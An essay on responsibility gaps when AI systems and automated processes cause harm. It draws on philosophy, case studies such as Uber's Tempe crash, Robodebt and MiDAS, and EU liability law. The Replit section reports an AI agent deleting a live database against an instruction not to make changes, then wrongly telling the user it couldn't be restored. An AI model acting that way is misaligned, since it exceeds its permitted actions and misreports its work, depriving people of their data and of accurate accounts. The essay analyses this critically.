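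### Whether the gap is rare or harmless

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a gap, arguing that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can take in new kinds of technology. When an agent does harm, people can demand reasons from its developer, restrict what the agent may do and insist on repairs, all of which are ways of holding someone or something responsible. This is a good answer for three of the four gaps. For culpability, it comes close to answering a different question, because reconfiguring an agent isn't blaming it.

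Peter Königs, in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), asks people who worry about gaps to say exactly when one occurs and why it would be bad. The second question is harder for them. Nobody needs to deserve blame for the £90 jacket refund, as long as the shop can explain it and stop it happening again. Insurance or a legal duty to pay can address some of the harms that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci list by compensating victims, and the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to be careful. A victim's anger is harder to deal with when there is no one to blame, although victims of storms and rare diseases have to live with that too.

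So a culpability gap may do little damage where those arrangements exist, and a good deal more where they don't.

Nobody has counted how often real gaps in responsibility occur. In many incidents, someone made an avoidable mistake, like the configuration error behind the break-ins by Anthropic's models. That suggests real gaps are rarer than thought experiments imply. But after any accident, an investigator can find some setting that would have prevented it, and calling every such setting a fault would rule out gaps by definition. As Thompson found with disasters in government, people may deserve blame for several small faults without deserving it for the whole result.

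### Gaps that might be welcome

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher warned that people want to punish someone for serious harm and, because a robot is not a suitable target, may punish a scapegoat instead. But in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he argued that some responsibility gaps are beneficial.

A doctor may have one ventilator and two patients who will die without it. There may be no right answer, and whoever chooses will live with the decision for years. If the doctor passes the choice to a colleague, the colleague bears that burden instead. Passing it to a machine does less harm, because a machine has no conscience to burden. But this relieves the doctor only if people then accept that nobody is to blame for who died, which means accepting the responsibility gap.

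Danaher's argument is plausible for choices that really are tragic, though hospitals could get some of the same relief by drawing lots. But someone still has to decide what the machine should count as a reason. If it weighs age, the architect who told it to has made much of the tragic choice, through what can look like an ordinary software setting. The family will also want an explanation, and Danaher's argument gives no reason to deny them one. An organisation would be tempted to call any unpopular decision tragic, so a hospital that delegated such choices would need to show that its doctors had found no better option.

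### Meaningful human control

Another approach is to design systems so that responsibility gaps are less likely to arise. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend "meaningful human control", an idea Santoni de Sio developed with Jeroen van den Hoven in 2018. It sets two conditions but doesn't require a person to approve each action.

*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. When the shop's agent refunded the ten-week-old jacket, the returns policy was a relevant reason but made no difference to what the agent did. The agent therefore failed the tracking condition, although nothing had malfunctioned.

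*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. At the shop, neither the manager nor the technician understood how the policy and the permissions worked together, so the refund can't be traced to anyone in this sense.

A system can meet one condition and fail the other. For example, an agent that applies the returns policy perfectly meets the tracking condition, but it fails the tracing condition if nobody in the shop knows how it works. Approval alone isn't enough, because the bookkeeper who clicks through forty prompts in ten minutes can stop any payment but has no time to learn what it is for.

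The weak point is the word "relevant", because the people involved can have conflicting reasons. The owner wants fewer refunds, customers want fair treatment, and the law may support either. An agent that faithfully tracks the owner's reasons could still cheat customers. The conditions also offer more guidance on how to build a system than on whom to blame for one that fails them. But they do supply a standard that the deployment reply lacks. By that standard, a manager who puts an agent to work without checking that it responds to the policy, or that anyone understands it, has omitted a specific check.

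### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to turn the responsibility gap into mathematics. They model a group of people and AI agents who produce an outcome together, and ask whether anyone could divide responsibility for it fairly among them. Each member *i* gets a share ρᵢ, and the division must satisfy four axioms:

- *Attributability*: a member has a share only if their action changed the probability of the outcome.
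- *Foreseeability Bound*: a member's share can't exceed κᵢ, the probability of the outcome given what they did and what they knew when they acted.
- *Non-Vacuity*: at least one member's share reaches a minimum, τ, fixed in advance.
- *Completeness*: the shares add up to 1.

The impossibility arises only in a feedback loop that contains at least one person and one AI agent. In one example, a diagnostic agent informs a treatment agent, a physician reviews the recommended treatment, and the physician's updates go back to the diagnostic agent. If people receive AI output but send nothing back, the theorem doesn't apply, however autonomous the agents are.

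Each AI agent in the loop gets an autonomy score between 0 and 1. The score multiplies how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve by how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Call the lowest score Λ. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member of the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. A loop of |C| members can then carry at most |C| × (1 − Λ) of the responsibility. Completeness requires that total to reach 1, so no division works when

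Λ > 1 − 1/|C_min|,

where |C_min| is the number of members in the smallest such loop. The table shows what happens at an autonomy score of 0.7, where each member can carry at most 0.3.

| Members of the loop | Threshold | Most they can carry together | Left unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.2 | None |
| 10 | 0.90 | 3.0 | None |

Three of the axioms produce the contradiction. Under Attributability, only members of the loop can bear responsibility. The Foreseeability Bound limits each member's share, but Completeness requires the shares to add up to the full amount. The contradiction doesn't depend on Non-Vacuity, though that axiom rules out more systems if τ is high.

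The Foreseeability Bound is the hardest axiom to accept. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend may have a 5% chance of hitting someone. Under this axiom, he could bear at most 5% of the responsibility for the crash, so Completeness would fail even with one driver and no AI. People normally use the size of a risk to judge whether someone should have taken it, not to cap their blame. The claim that a fair division always exists below the threshold has the same problem, because it assumes that the members' foresight adds up to at least 1, which it won't for a rare accident.

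The limit of 1 − Λ is also doubtful. Tibebu and Shemtaga derive it from how little anyone can know about an agent's next action, but the overall result of many actions can be predictable even when each action is not. A casino, for example, can't predict a single spin of the wheel but is still nearly certain to be ahead at the end of the year.

The model also leaves out the people whom the deployment reply would hold responsible. In the model, nobody outside the loop affects the outcomes, so nobody outside it can have a share of the responsibility. That excludes a manager who wrote the objective and a company that built the agent, unless they also take part while it runs. Because the theorem assumes that these people aren't responsible, it can't refute the view that they answer for their choices.

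Shares of responsibility can also go to software. In the hospital loop, the autonomy scores are 0.255 and 0.175, far below the threshold of 0.67, so Tibebu and Shemtaga count the system as governable. But two of its three members are AI agents. If only people can bear moral responsibility, the physician can bear at most 82.5% of it, which leaves at least 17.5% that no one bears, even in a system counted as governable.

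Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the result on 3,000 randomly generated systems, each with five people and five AI agents, and found unassigned responsibility only above the threshold. But they calculated the unassigned amount from the same formula as the threshold, so this finding was almost guaranteed. They acknowledge that the simulations check only whether the model is internally consistent. The autonomy scores in their examples are also illustrative. One trading system comes close to the threshold with a score of 0.621, but nobody measured that score on a real trading floor.

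Shared liability avoids the impossibility result because it doesn't divide liability among the defendants. Under joint and several liability, a court can make each of several defendants liable for the whole of a harm that can't be split. With three defendants, the "shares" add up to 300%, and none is limited by what that defendant foresaw. This works because the court is deciding who must pay the victim, not how much blame each defendant deserves. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept this solution and leave the mathematics of group responsibility to a later paper. They also note that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. Audita also avoids the contradiction, because it grades causes without making the grades add up to 1.

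So the theorem is best read as a warning against one way of assigning responsibility, which requires dividing every harm into individual percentages and lets no one's percentage exceed their foresight.

### When agents pass work along

Moral responsibility may also diminish with each step that agents carry out, even when the steps form no loop. A 2026 framework in the journal *Digital Society* calls this a "responsibility cascade", according to SmarterArticles' summary. For example, one model might draft a plan, another retrieve the data, and a tool carry out the transaction.

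The bookkeeper might ask her firm's AI system to pay the week's bills. A planning agent decides which bills are urgent, a second agent fetches the orders, a third matches them, and a fourth pays. Each agent treats the previous one's output as settled. Even if she could predict each agent's choice 90% of the time, and her errors were independent, she would predict all four correctly only 66% of the time, or 35% with ten agents. She chose the goal, but each handover takes the payment further from what she had in mind.

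The bookkeeper's loss of knowledge in this example doesn't mean that all responsibility is lost too. Whoever connected ten agents in a row could have foreseen that the result would be hard to predict, and could have put a limit on the last one. The cascade therefore describes the bookkeeper's position better than the architect's.

When agents trigger each other's actions, it is harder to identify the architect responsible. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) concludes that responsibility is then spread across owners, users and designers, and is hard to attribute clearly. It attributes this partly to a lack of foundations such as verifiable identity and reliable authentication. Signed delegations would supply some of these, and at least show who had authorised whom.

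Companies often have a person give final approval to an AI system's work. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) describes software teams in which agents write code changes, automated checks test some properties of those changes, and human reviewers approve them. The reviewers' time is fixed while the number of changes grows, so they formally approve more and more code that they don't understand. More automated checks make this worse, because reviewers rely on them and look less closely at the code.

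According to the paper, the problem will persist unless organisations redraw the boundaries between decisions or make someone responsible for whole batches of changes, or for the system, rather than for each decision. A team lead who was responsible for the whole system, and had authority over it, could slow the agents down until the reviewers caught up. A reviewer usually can't do this, but the reviewer's name appears beside the change when something breaks.

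## Who was blamed when automated systems failed

The reviewer whose name appears beside a change nobody understood risks becoming what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) explains that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it, but this protects the system's reputation instead of a person. Companies may arrange this on purpose, or it may happen by accident.

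### The operators at Three Mile Island

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the plant's cooling water. The reactor shut itself down and a relief valve opened to release pressure, both as designed, but the valve then jammed open and let cooling water drain away. The backup supply was useless because someone had left another valve closed after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed that valve's position.

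The operators then made the accident worse. They had no direct gauge for the water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

Less than two weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but it also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Most people took the humans at fault to be the control room operators, but others had designed the room without a water gauge, ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, and told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money.

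Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes, but she objects that people judged those mistakes as if the operators had known what the machine was doing.

Rules can also make a person answerable for an automated system before anything goes wrong. US aviation regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the aircraft and the final authority on its operation, however much of the flying the computer does. An autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the autopilot has by definition worked correctly, so only the pilot can be at fault.

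Operators don't always get the blame. Newspapers blamed the computer for the Therac-25 radiation overdoses. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects moral crumple zones to form mainly in the first days after a highly publicised accident, when people know who was operating the machine but no one has yet studied it.

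Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often people are blamed for failures they had little control over. Applying the idea also requires judging how much control counts as "little", which is difficult in the best-documented case involving a self-driving car.

### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and a test operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed.

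The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and cameras. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | The software detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
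| 5.2 to 1.5 | It keeps changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a curve, and Herzberg is where an attentive driver would normally look |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and holds back from braking for one second |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds as the software starts to slow the car gently |
| 0.02 | Vasquez begins to steer away |
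| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't predict her path. Uber had deliberately added a one-second delay to stop the car from braking hard for false alarms, and the software didn't warn the driver when the delay began.

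The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Vasquez had looked down at the console for 34% of the time the car was moving. Records showed her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. Her lawyers later disputed what she had been looking at, saying that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was reading messages on a work phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

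Several of Uber's decisions had left the safety driver as the only protection. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking on. In the simulations, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

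About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it put more cars on the road. It had cameras pointing at the operators but rarely reviewed the footage, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had ever checked Vasquez's. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department. Its head of operations did the safety manager's job without any background in safety management.

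The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more emphasis on the company, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe*, 2019).

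Visual Expert, a website on human factors, calls the NTSB's ranking of causes highly surprising, given that the agency accepted the research on how badly people monitor automation. The NTSB's report describes Vasquez's distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency". If most people in that seat would eventually stop watching, it is odd to treat Vasquez as the main cause and the decision to rely on her as a secondary one. The NTSB's job is to prevent accidents, and its report states that it does not assign fault or blame, but most people who hear that someone was the "probable cause" of a death will take it as blame.

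The courts dealt only with Vasquez. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the charging decision to another county's attorney, Sheila Polk. In March 2019, Polk wrote in a letter that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that the letter gave no further reasons. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car alone, but the prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only".

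Vasquez fits Elish's description only in part. She had a brake pedal, an unobstructed view and enough time, and she had broken a rule against using phones, so she deserves some blame by any ordinary standard of control and knowledge. Elish was writing before the final report, when it still seemed possible that Vasquez had been looking at the screen that monitored the car.

Vasquez's control of the car depended on her staying alert, though it had already driven her round the same route 73 times. Uber's managers had several ways to prevent the crash without relying on her attention at ten o'clock at night. They could have left the Volvo's automatic braking on, kept a second operator in the car or watched the videos of operators at work. It was reasonable for a court to examine Vasquez's actions, but it is harder to defend the fact that the managers' decisions never came before one.

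One argument for prosecuting the operator is that it will make others watch the road. Uber had already tried threats, yet in the eleven months before the crash it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the rest. The threats may have failed because Uber checked so seldom that operators expected not to be caught. When testing resumed, Uber again put two people in each car and installed a camera that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

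### Explaining decisions that someone else made

Many workers who use AI have to answer to customers, though few will face prosecution. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) found that AI played three roles in the jobs of the 16 workers interviewed.

- As an *assistant*, it advised six doctors, who made the final decision and answered for it.
- As an *arbiter*, it approved or refused loans, and five bank workers explained its decisions to customers.
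- As a *manager*, it assigned shifts and resources or recommended choices to five workers in restaurants, recruitment, marketing and supply chains.

The bank workers had the clearest mismatch between authority and accountability. One said that customers ask the person in front of them why the bank turned them down, "even though I didn't make the decision". Another had two customers who were friends in very similar situations, but the system approved one and refused the other. He could only apologize to the second and say he didn't know why. Two branch managers had seen the system refuse people whose bankruptcies followed a medical emergency or a natural disaster. They thought it had failed to account for what mattered in these cases, but they had few ways to give it feedback.

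In the manager role, workers could sometimes refuse, but refusing was harder than agreeing. A recruiting director said that his team usually followed the AI's recommendation, and that only those who disagreed had to explain themselves to the others. Over time, such a rule would make following the AI safer for employees worried about blame, whether or not the AI was right.

Lee and colleagues call this pattern *accountability-authority asymmetry*, in which workers still answer for outcomes after the authority over them has moved to the system. They recommend that banks give staff a way to correct decisions that didn't account for something important, and explanations they can pass on to customers, including what would have changed the result.

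A sample of sixteen people can't show how common this is. All the arbiters were in banking, and nearly all the assistants and managers were in separate fields of their own, so the differences may come from the industry as much as from the AI's role. Lee and colleagues interviewed no customers, designers or senior managers. The study covers any deployed system that produces decisions, including ones that follow fixed rules, so it is only indirect evidence about newer AI agents.

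A bank chooses its lending software, decides how far staff can override it, and can change both decisions. The loan officer lacks that authority, but someone more senior has it. Saying that authority moves "to the system" can mislead, because it makes that person harder to identify.

### Robodebt

In the Australian scheme known as Robodebt, the government removed most of its staff from the process of assessing welfare debts and sent debt notices directly to the public.

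Australian welfare recipients report their income every two weeks, and their benefit depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office holds annual totals. When the two didn't match, officials used to investigate, for example by asking employers for pay records. From 2016, software compared the records, sent letters and calculated debts. If the recipient didn't supply other evidence, the software divided the annual income evenly across the year's fortnights.

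Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the tax year, loses the job, and then claims benefits and truthfully reports earning nothing. The tax office has a total of A$13,000 for the year. The software divides this by 26 fortnights and treats the resulting A$500 as income the person hid in every fortnight on benefits. It then calculates a debt the person does not owe, even though the arithmetic is correct.

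The old process needed people to find evidence, which limited it to about 20,000 cases a year. At its height, the new process started about that many in a week. The Federal Court later put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from roughly 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that amount.

The law required the government to prove that a debt existed, but in practice recipients had to disprove it, often with payslips from several years earlier and from employers that no longer existed. The first letters didn't include the phone number of the team handling the cases.

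Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging of this kind didn't fit the legislation. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who worked on the cases, wrote to the head of her department in 2017 to warn that the debts were wrong, but the scheme continued until late 2019.

A royal commission, which can compel evidence, reported in July 2023. Its commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejects the finding. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times, but it couldn't penalise those who had already left. The national anti-corruption commission opened an investigation in 2025.

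Senior people eventually had to answer, about seven years after the letters began. By then hundreds of thousands of people had lived with an accusation of cheating. Two mothers told the royal commission that their sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

### MiDAS

Michigan had made nearly the same mistake a few years earlier, with harsher consequences for each person affected. In October 2013 the state's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud. The software compared claims with employers' records and sometimes spread a worker's earnings evenly over three months, much as Robodebt spread them over a year.

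When it found a mismatch, MiDAS sent the claimant an online questionnaire. If the claimant didn't reply within ten days, or gave an answer that the software treated as incriminating, the system recorded a finding of fraud. Some people had stopped claiming benefits long before and no longer checked the account where the questionnaire arrived. Michigan law at the time allowed a penalty of four times the benefit. A claimant accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 could owe $5,000 plus interest, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

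Fraud requires intent, and a mismatch between two records is not evidence of intent, because it could equally come from a typing error or an employer's mistake. MiDAS therefore automated the judgement that someone had lied.

In an early review of 22,427 of these automatic findings, the state concluded that 93% did not involve fraud. The agency's final count, published in 2017, covered all 62,784 findings from the period.

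| How the agency reached the finding | Findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Human involvement seems to have helped, though employees may also have handled different kinds of cases. An official process that wrongly accuses people of fraud 44% of the time is still very bad. Putting an employee back into MiDAS would have reduced the number of victims, but roughly 10,000 wrong findings would have remained, each with an employee to blame. Australia's old system worked better because its officers gathered new evidence instead of simply approving the computer's output.

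Michigan stopped making automatic findings in 2015. It refunded money and later agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had falsely accused.

Neither agency had an operator close enough to the decision to serve as a moral crumple zone, so the blame fell on people outside the agencies whom the software had accused. Elish describes a milder case involving Google's early self-driving cars. Reports on their collisions nearly always blamed the other drivers, though many of those drivers had run into the back of a Google car that may have been driving in a way they didn't expect.

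### An agent deletes a database

The clearest case so far with an AI agent turned out differently. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a network for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit that writes and runs software from instructions in ordinary English. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it then deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

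When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had panicked and made a "catastrophic error in judgment." It also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and the restoration worked.

Such a message does not amount to taking responsibility, though it is easily mistaken for it. The agent had no job to lose and no money to repay, and a model can generate a plausible confession without reliable access to why it did something. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, answered for the deletion, saying publicly that it was unacceptable and should never have been possible. He offered Lemkin a refund and announced that Replit would automatically keep the development database separate from the live one.

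That fix also shows that Replit had more control than Lemkin. He could only instruct the agent, while Replit could have blocked the agent from the live database, as it later did. Some commentators blamed Lemkin for letting an experimental agent near real data. That is partly fair, but the product was meant for people who don't know how to keep an agent away from real data themselves.

Nearly everything public about the incident comes from Lemkin's posts and Replit's replies. Still, it fits poorly with Elish's account of timing. The failure was sudden, public and embarrassing, and Replit took the blame within days. Lemkin was a customer with a large audience, and he could post the agent's messages as evidence. If a junior employee at his firm had been typing the instructions, people might first have asked why the employee had given the agent access.

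### Power, sight and blame

The table sets the cases side by side.

| Case | Who held authority | Who could see the error | Who got the blame | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Uber, over the software and staffing; Vasquez, over the brakes | Vasquez, for two to four seconds, if she was watching | Vasquez in court; Uber only in the NTSB's report | Herzberg, with her life; Vasquez, with a conviction; Uber, in a private settlement with relatives |
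| Bank loans | The bank | Sometimes the loan officer | The loan officer, in front of the customer | The customer, who got no loan |
| Robodebt | Ministers and senior officials | Recipients, front-line staff and government lawyers | Recipients; years later, officials and ministers | Recipients, then taxpayers |
| MiDAS | The unemployment agency | Claimants, if they saw the questionnaire | Claimants | Claimants, then the state |
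| Replit | Replit, over the product's limits; Lemkin, over where to use it | Lemkin, once the data had gone | Replit, and to some extent Lemkin | Lemkin, in lost time; Replit, which offered a refund |

In most of these cases, the people best placed to notice the error had little or no power to change the system. Colleen Taylor knew the debts were wrong but could only write a letter. The branch managers knew why a customer had gone bankrupt but had nowhere to enter the reason.

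People with authority were usually blamed only after somebody made them produce documents. The NTSB obtained Uber's data, and the royal commission obtained the legal advice. Lemkin didn't need an investigator because he had the messages on his own screen. Someone who receives a letter from a welfare agency has no comparable records, and without them it is very hard to prove that a machine made a mistake.

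These cases are well known because they went badly and became public. Firms presumably handle many other failures fairly and quietly, and in some the employee who takes the blame simply leaves, but nobody knows how common each outcome is.

### Naming one accountable person

After an automated system fails, organisations often can't agree on who was to blame. Gaetano (2026), in *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?*, reports that different studies point to the chief technology officer, the vendor or the board. A popular remedy is to name one accountable person for each AI system before anything goes wrong.

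Expert opinion supports at least part of this idea. In a September 2026 panel run by MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy BCG, most experts warned against treating agents as autonomous decision makers. In an earlier survey by the same two organisations, 69% of executives agreed that holding AI agents accountable requires new ways of managing, according to BCG's *What Happens When AI Stops Asking Permission* (2025).

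But an expert can agree that a person must answer for an agent without having a view on which person. The panel's result is a good reason to reject "the AI did it" as an explanation, but it isn't evidence that naming someone prevents harm or leads to fairer blame. Testing that would require comparing organisations that name people with those that don't.

Naming a responsible person most clearly benefits people outside the organisation. Robodebt recipients who had kept their payslips needed someone who had to read them and reply, and Michigan's claimants needed the same. Accountability in Bovens's sense can't begin until there is someone to question, and a name on the letter would have provided that person in 2016 instead of 2023. Naming someone may also help prevent failures. An official who had to sign for 20,000 debts every week might have asked to see the legal advice.

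The organisation may name whoever is nearest as the accountable person. McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* recommends that where people lead the work, the person or team deploying an agent should own its outputs and answer for oversight and compliance. It sensibly treats configuring and training the agent as a separate line of accountability. But when an employer requires staff to use an agent, the decision to deploy it is the employer's, as it was with Vasquez and the car.

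Tempe is a warning against relying on a named person. Everybody knew the driver was supposed to watch the road, which made it easy to prosecute her and stop there. Australia had a minister formally responsible for the welfare agency throughout Robodebt, and this didn't stop the scheme. The driver had too little power over the system, while the ministers had plenty but were far removed from the evidence, and some of the people in between had reasons not to bring it to them.

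Aviation has the longest experience with making a named person responsible, and it gives that person, the captain, the authority to refuse to take off, divert the flight or switch off the autopilot. But Elish argues that computers have taken over much of the control while the captain's responsibility has stayed the same. A captain can't redesign the warning system during a flight, so an inquiry that examines only the captain's actions will miss some of the causes.

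A company can test its choice of accountable person against a failure it already knows about. Naming Vasquez would have changed nothing about the Uber crash. If Uber had named its head of operations, that person could have ordered regular checks of the camera footage and could at least have objected to removing the second operator. The head of operations would also have needed to know what the footage showed, because a senior manager who receives no reports can stop a system but has no reason to. Whoever the company names therefore needs a regular sample of the system's mistakes as well as the authority to switch it off.

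Naming someone in advance makes them accountable for a failure but doesn't mean they are to blame for it. After a failure, that person has to find out what caused it and say who made which decision. If the online shop names its customer service manager as accountable for the refund agent, the manager has to explain the next bad refund to the owner. The explanation may be that in June the manager asked for a limit on refunds and the owner refused to pay for it.

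## How the law assigns liability when no one was operating

The manager's explanation may satisfy the shop's owner, but the owner is still £90 short. A court can make somebody else bear that loss without finding that anyone deserves blame. Current law treats AI as property, as *Operational Agency* (2026) explains, so an AI system has no duties or liability of its own, and any claim has to be against a person or a company.

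### What the victim has to prove

*Negligence* is the most general route to liability. The victim must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. With an AI agent, the careless act must be something people did earlier, such as giving it unlimited access to a payment account. If everyone took reasonable care and the agent still caused harm, the victim's claim fails. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't remove the risk that an agent will harm outsiders.

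Under *product liability*, the victim must prove that a product was defective, that the defect caused the harm, and that the law covers harm of that kind. They needn't prove that the manufacturer was careless. In practice, proving a defect can be much like proving carelessness, because American courts often judge a design by whether a reasonable, safer one was available.

To hold an employer liable for an employee's wrong, the victim must prove that the employee committed it in the course of the job. A principal, someone who authorises another person (the agent) to act for them, can similarly be liable for what the agent does within that authority. An AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites the Restatement, an influential summary of American case law, under which a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent. So if a clerk cheats a customer,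 the shop is liable for the clerk's wrong, but if software does the same thing, the customer must show that the shop itself did something wrong.

*Strict liability* requires the least proof. The victim must show that the harm came from something covered by a strict liability rule, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. No general strict liability rule covers AI agents.

The shop could try each route to recover the £90 that its agent refunded on a ten-week-old jacket.

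| Route | Whom the shop might sue | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The agent's developer | Courts seldom award purely financial losses unless the defendant had taken on a special responsibility to the victim |
| Product liability | The agent's developer | The agent injured nobody and damaged no property |
| Employer's liability | An outside IT firm, if it employed the technician who set up the payment account | The shop must first prove that the technician was careless, and the loss is again only money |
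| Strict liability | The developer | No strict rule applies |

That leaves the contract between the shop and the developer, which the developer probably wrote. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that customers of the bank JPMorgan bear the losses their AI agents cause. The shop would most likely have to absorb the £90, which it could manage for one jacket but less easily if the same thing happened with a thousand.

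### Oversight and logs in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, is meant to prevent harm rather than compensate for it. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as software that sorts job applications or scores people for credit, but it does not list agents that handle refunds.

Developers of high-risk systems must build them so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out what an overseer must be able to do:

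- understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

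A high-risk system must also record events automatically. Deployers must use it according to the instructions, monitor it, report risks and assign competent people to oversee it. They must keep the logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year to delay them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards needed for high-risk systems.

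The duty concerning automation bias is the least convincing, because radiologists and programmers who could see the evidence still accepted wrong answers. The Act at least puts part of the burden on the developer, who chooses what the overseer sees. But the fines for breaking the Act do not go to the person who was refused a job.

### Software as a product

Victims get more help from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive. It covers products that companies first sell or put into use after 8 December 2026, and it expressly counts software as a product. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

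Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The court must consider, among other things, how the product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. This bears on the responsibility gap, Matthias's argument that a manufacturer can't fairly answer for behaviour that a machine learned after it was sold. The Directive normally lets a manufacturer escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the cause was software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A company that can still send updates counts as having control.

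Proof is usually the hardest part of a case against a software company, because the company has the records. Under the Directive, a court can order the company to disclose the evidence it holds once the claimant has presented enough to make the claim plausible. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect is likely for the court to presume one. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

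Suppose an agent that manages a family's computer deletes ten years of photographs. The family must show what they lost, but they don't need to find the faulty step inside a neural network, because an agent that wipes files it was told to tidy has probably malfunctioned in an obvious way. The developer can't rely on a contract clause excluding liability, because the Directive makes such clauses ineffective against the injured person.

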